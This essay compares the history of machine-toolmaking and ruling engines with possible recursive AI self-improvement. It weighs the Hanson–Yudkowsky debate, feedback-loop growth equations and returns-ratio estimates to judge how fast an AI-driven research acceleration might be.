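The closest real example Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools for thinking. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But according to Hanson's *Friendly Teams* (2008), the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, and its tools had not made it radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson's explanation was that a useful tool requires thousands of small insights,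 which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why anyone should expect a small AI project to succeed where UberTool would fail.

Engelbart is only one case, and a team that runs out of money may not have reached the limit of its ideas. Toolmaking is better evidence for Hanson's explanation, since several people invented the slide-rest and Whitworth learned from Maudslay. But a trade can accelerate without any one firm dominating it, so UberTool could fail even if its tools set off rapid growth elsewhere. Hanson's examples of faster growth replacing slower growth include the shift from farming to industry, and machine tools were part of that shift.

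### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools had not improved the minds that designed them. A word processor makes it easier to type an idea, but the hard part is having the idea. If typing is a tenth as much of the work as the inventor believes, an expected gain of 20 per cent falls to 2 per cent.

Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) suggests testing how strong a loop is by giving the people improving a technology a much better version of it and seeing how much faster they work. At the time, chips were doubling in power about every 18 months. Yudkowsky guessed that if Intel's engineers received computers from ten years in the future, sealed so they couldn't copy the design, the next doubling might take 17 months instead of 18. A commenter objected that nobody could design modern chips without modern computers, and Yudkowsky answered that clusters of older ones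 would do. He admitted that he didn't know how Intel worked, so the guess is weak evidence.

Yudkowsky then imagined that the engineers were themselves programs running on the chips they designed. Once the chips doubled in speed, the engineers would think twice as fast, so the next doubling would take nine months and the one after that four and a half. Infinitely many doublings would fit into three years. He used this scenario, which he did not consider realistic, to show the difference between engineers who use computers and engineers who run on them. Hanson objected that the model left out factors found in even the simplest models of economic growth, and that a circle of tools helping each other does not have to accelerate.

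In the Jones equation, the disagreement is about the value of φ, the effect of better technology on research effort. φ is small for human engineers who use chips, but 1 for AI engineers, which run on them.

MIT's ruling engines come close to Yudkowsky's test. The A engine began as worn parts and took seven years to produce its main result. The B engine, which began as a far more accurate machine, took nine. Its task was harder because its gratings were wider, but starting with a much better machine clearly didn't bring the next improvement sooner.

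### A loop below the threshold

It is easy to accept that toolmaking was a self-improving loop, since almost every technology contributes to its own improvement in some way. Better machines did help improve accuracy, but so much of the accuracy came from geometry and light that a sceptic could say toolmaking isn't a real test of Good's argument. The loop was real but weak, which is enough for the premise but makes the comparison with a stronger loop less informative.

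It is harder to show that toolmaking did not accelerate on its own, because progress seems to have sped up in about 1800–1840 and again in the 1980s. Growing demand contributed to the first burst and computer control to the second, so neither came entirely from better tools. If accuracy otherwise improved steadily, r × φ was below 1.

Even so, a weak loop reveals little about what a stronger one would do. Suppose outside causes make research effort grow by g₀ a year, and better technology adds φ × g_A. In steady growth, the technology's growth rate is r times the total growth in effort:

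g_A = r × (g₀ + φ × g_A)

Solving for g_A gives:

g_A = r × g₀ / (1 − r × φ)

If r × g₀ is 3 per cent, the technology grows by 3 per cent a year with no feedback. It grows by 4.3 per cent if r × φ is 0.3, and by 30 per cent if r × φ is 0.9. At 1 there is no steady growth rate. The same kind of loop could therefore raise growth slightly or tenfold, depending only on its strength. Burtsev likewise argues that AI progress would start to amplify itself when the whole research system crossed a stability boundary, not when AI reached a particular level of intelligence. The toolmaking record covers only loops below that boundary.

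### Were measurement, materials and skill to blame?

Toolmaking might have been slow for the simpler reason that people had to do all the designing, since lathes can't design lathes. After 1935 ordinary machining improved faster than the best calibrations of gauge blocks, so measurement was probably not holding it back. Maudslay's men learned the most advanced methods of their day in about two years. If the main constraint was the need for human designers, AI could remove it, and the slow pace of toolmaking would be no guide to how fast AI could improve.

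The ruling engines are the best answer to this objection, because they show that physical limits slowed at least the most accurate work. Their builders were skilled and had eager customers, but they spent decades struggling with screws that sagged, diamonds that wore down, and errors they couldn't see during a run. Someone who thought a hundred times as fast would still have had to wait days for each grating.

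AI research has limits that resemble all three. Researchers can't reliably test some of their most important results, they depend on chips and data, and they need good judgement about which ideas to pursue. But these limits may constrain AI research much less than they constrained toolmaking. In their note, METR researchers consider possible shortages of data and computing power, and the possibility that AI will become good only at certain parts of research. They don't find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

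Several limits together may be likely to stop an acceleration early even if no single one is. If there are five independent limits, each with a 20 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 67 per cent. The limits probably aren't independent, since more computing power can make up for some weaknesses in data, so the true figure could be lower. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI systems improving algorithms on their own may quickly run into diminishing returns, and say that people have widely observed this informally.

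The last step, from similar limits to gradual progress, is the weakest, because a limit can determine how far a loop goes without slowing it much along the way. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) guesses that if AI improving its own software causes a period of rapid progress, there is about a 60 per cent chance that it will fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it will fit in more than ten. Three years of progress in one would be too fast to call gradual, even if it then stopped, but it would be less than the explosion that Good predicted.

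### The stalls that ended

The same history also supports an argument for fast progress. Gauge-block calibration, ruling engines and cutting tools each seemed stuck until someone found a new reference or a new way to treat steel, then improved quickly. AI researchers who seem stuck today might similarly find a better way to test ideas and make several years' progress at once.

AI may also depend less on advances from outside the loop. Toolmakers had to wait for physicists to make purer lamps and for metallurgists to make better steel, because machine tools couldn't do that research. An AI system that is good at many sciences could work on its own chips, data and tests.

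But stalls that never ended are easier to forget. The most accurate measurements of gauge blocks have not changed dramatically in 70 years, and diamond tools still wear out quickly on steel. Even when people knew what to do, the wait could be long. Michelson had thought of controlling a ruling engine with light by 1915, but a suitable lamp was not available until about 1950.

Faster-thinking researchers would have shortened Michelson's 35-year wait, but perhaps not by much. *Sustained Strong Recursion* considers a ten-year stall in a world where researchers run on their own chips. If they think 64 times as fast as people, the stall lasts about eight weeks of calendar time. This assumes that thinking takes up all the time, and Yudkowsky notes that the speed of sensors and robotic hands could matter instead. If half of Michelson's wait was for thinking and half for physical work, thinking 64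 times as fast would have cut it only to just under 18 years.

### How AI differs from a lathe

**Doing the research.** AI can do some of the design work, which no lathe could. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's staff wrote all their own code and documents in 2021–2023, but that by 2025–2026 AI agents could write and edit entire files. AI's ability to do design work raises φ directly, so it is the most important of the differences. φ also seems to be rising. Cunningham and colleagues judge that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 increased research productivity much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Toolmaking shows no sign of a similar trend.

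AI may not improve equally at everything. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from the broad abilities that most of the economy needs. They think a self-sustaining acceleration in the near term is more likely in narrow abilities, especially where a computer can check the work. AI might then solve famous problems in mathematics while progressing slowly in messier fields. But narrow progress could spread to broader abilities. For example, a system trained only to improve algorithms might find one that lets AI learn new skills from much less data.

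**Copying.** When a toolmaker improved a lathe, the older lathes in other workshops stayed as they were, and each new lathe had its own small errors. An AI company can copy a new model exactly, at almost no cost, to every computer it owns. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, written in February 2026, predicted that each leading American AI company's effective workforce would grow from thousands to tens of thousands within a year or two, and then to hundreds of thousands.

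Copying also makes tacit skill much easier to pass on. A fitter who spent ten years learning to scrape can't teach that skill to an apprentice in an afternoon, but a copy of an AI model can do everything the original can, even if nobody understands how. Copying doesn't help with skills that no model has learned yet. The copies have to share the company's chips, and they may waste effort by having the same ideas.

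**AI's turns are shorter.** The exchange between boring mills and steam engines took roughly twenty years. If every later turn had taken as long, toolmaking would have completed about 12 turns since 1776. With a new model every six months, AI would complete 12 turns in six years. Changes to the software around a model can take effect in weeks or less.

Short turns of the loop make progress fast, but progress accelerates only if the turns keep getting shorter or achieving more. Forethought argues that they could keep getting shorter, because better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient. But companies have used much of that efficiency to train more capable models rather than to finish sooner. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used for training has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and the largest runs still take months.

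**Measurement.** A lathe could make parts for a measuring instrument but could not invent one. AI can write tests, check proofs and find faults in other models' work. Cunningham and colleagues suggest it could also help design the environments used to train future models. This might loosen one of the tightest limits on AI research.

A domed plate and a hollow plate can fit each other perfectly though neither is flat, so Whitworth needed a third plate to expose the error. Self-improving AI could also go wrong in this way. If one AI system writes the tests and another learns to pass them, the two can agree while sharing the same mistake. AI therefore needs some check that doesn't depend on either system, such as a proof checker, a laboratory result or a person who knows the answer.

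### Slow machines and fast software

Toolmaking was a physical loop, and there are good reasons to expect physical loops to run more slowly than software loops. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) compare AI that improves AI with robots that build robots in *The Industrial Explosion*, a rough research note from Forethought. They estimate that AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, while robot technology takes perhaps one to four years. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as training ends, but would need years to build millions of robots. Building a complex factory also takes longer than training an AI system.

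Davidson and Hadshar also expect AI to automate physical work later than office work, partly because it has far less data on physical tasks to learn from. If they are right, an estimate based on toolmaking would understate how fast AI could improve.

But they think physical loops could speed up. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. They tentatively estimate that, with plenty of AI to direct the work, self-replicating robots could at first double in number in about a year. Eventually, each doubling might take only days or weeks. As evidence that this is possible, they cite fruit flies, which have brains and can double in number in days.

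Suppose the robots at first double every year and their cost halves after every three doublings, which is the rate Davidson and Hadshar give for the economy as a whole. Halving the cost doubles the growth rate. The first three doublings then take three years, the next three take 18 months and the next three take nine months, so the total time approaches six years. The returns ratio is only one third, which would be too low for a loop to accelerate through better ideas alone. The robots' growth accelerates anyway because they can multiply without new ideas, and each improvement makes them multiply faster. Lathes couldn't do this because every new lathe needed a machinist to build and run it. Toolmaking may therefore have been slow mainly because it depended on people, and only partly because it was physical.

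### Can the economy explode?

In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Magnus Vinding rejects the sharp contrast between older tools and AI. People have always used a huge collection of existing tools to build the latest ones, and computers already do design calculations that no person could. Vinding quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who described Intel in 2010 as a self-improving "superintelligence" of people and machines. Intel's faster chips helped it design even faster ones, but its percentage growth slowed as the company got bigger.

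Vinding therefore treats the whole economy as the thing that improves itself. If a million times as many workers started improving software, they would soon run short of hardware and energy, and someone would have to improve those too. Whether an intelligence explosion is possible then depends on whether the economy can grow explosively. Vinding accepts that economic growth has sped up sharply in the past, but recent economic and hardware trends make him sceptical that it will do so again.

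Naam's example is weaker than it looks, because a company's sales can slow while its technology keeps improving quickly. Vinding's point about hardware and energy is stronger, but it depends on how soon they run short. There could be ten years' worth of software progress before then, or very little.

Including the whole economy can also make acceleration easier. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, better AI brings in money for more chips and data, and these economic loops add to the research loop. If the research loop has a strength of 0.56, as their generous estimate of current productivity implies, the economic loops need to add just over 0.44 for the total to pass the threshold of 1. Nobody has measured the economic loops well enough to say whether they add that much. They would also be slower than the research loop, since a company can install better software at once but may wait years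 for a new data centre.

### Choosing the comparison

Comparisons other than toolmaking give different answers. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, puts the returns ratio for software at about 1.25, above the closed-loop threshold of 1. This figure is based on work by Erdil and colleagues on fields such as computer vision and chess. The table compares it with the values for other cases.

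| Comparison | Returns ratio r | Would a closed loop accelerate? |
|---|---|---|
| American economy | about 0.3 | no |
| Machine tools | 0.4 to almost 6 | unclear |
| Software, such as computer vision and chess | about 1.25 | yes |
| Three subfields of AI research | 1.2 to 1.9 | yes |
| Computer chips | 2.6 to 7 | yes |

Someone who expects slow progress could choose the American economy as a comparison for AI, and someone who expects fast progress could choose chips. Software looks like the most natural comparison, but the estimates for it are not very reliable. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that they come from weak data and models that fit the problem poorly.

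Even the better data can't always separate how much researchers duplicate each other's work (λ) from how much harder ideas become to find (β). Erdil and colleagues find that technology and research effort in the American economy rose together with a correlation of 0.974, which makes 67 years of data about as useful as three for estimating λ and β separately. The data can still give a good estimate of r, but predicting how quickly a closed loop would accelerate also requires λ or β.

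Chess shows that r isn't the only thing that matters. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) traces chess programs from 1957 to 2019. They improved by an average of 37.6 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other, while their computing power grew about 100-million-fold. Differences in computing power explain 88 per cent of the variation in their performance, so progress depended heavily on an outside input, much as later ruling engines depended on electronics. Chess programs have been better than any human since about 2006, but this hasn't set off an explosion, because playing chess well doesn't help anyone write a better chess program.

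The human population is more like Good's machine than any tool is, because the people it adds can have ideas of their own. Its long acceleration ended largely because people had fewer children, which a model of ideas and food would not have predicted. If structure matters most, population is a better comparison than toolmaking, and it supports the possibility of both a long acceleration and an unexpected end to it.

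Yudkowsky's *New report* (2013), which introduces a longer paper on the intelligence explosion, argues against relying on supposedly similar historical events at all and recommends studying the underlying causes of growth instead. AI companies could do some of this directly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing power, to see how far one can replace the other. Since that would be expensive, a company could vary the number of AI workers instead of human ones. It could also ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing power, or both, which would be cheaper still.
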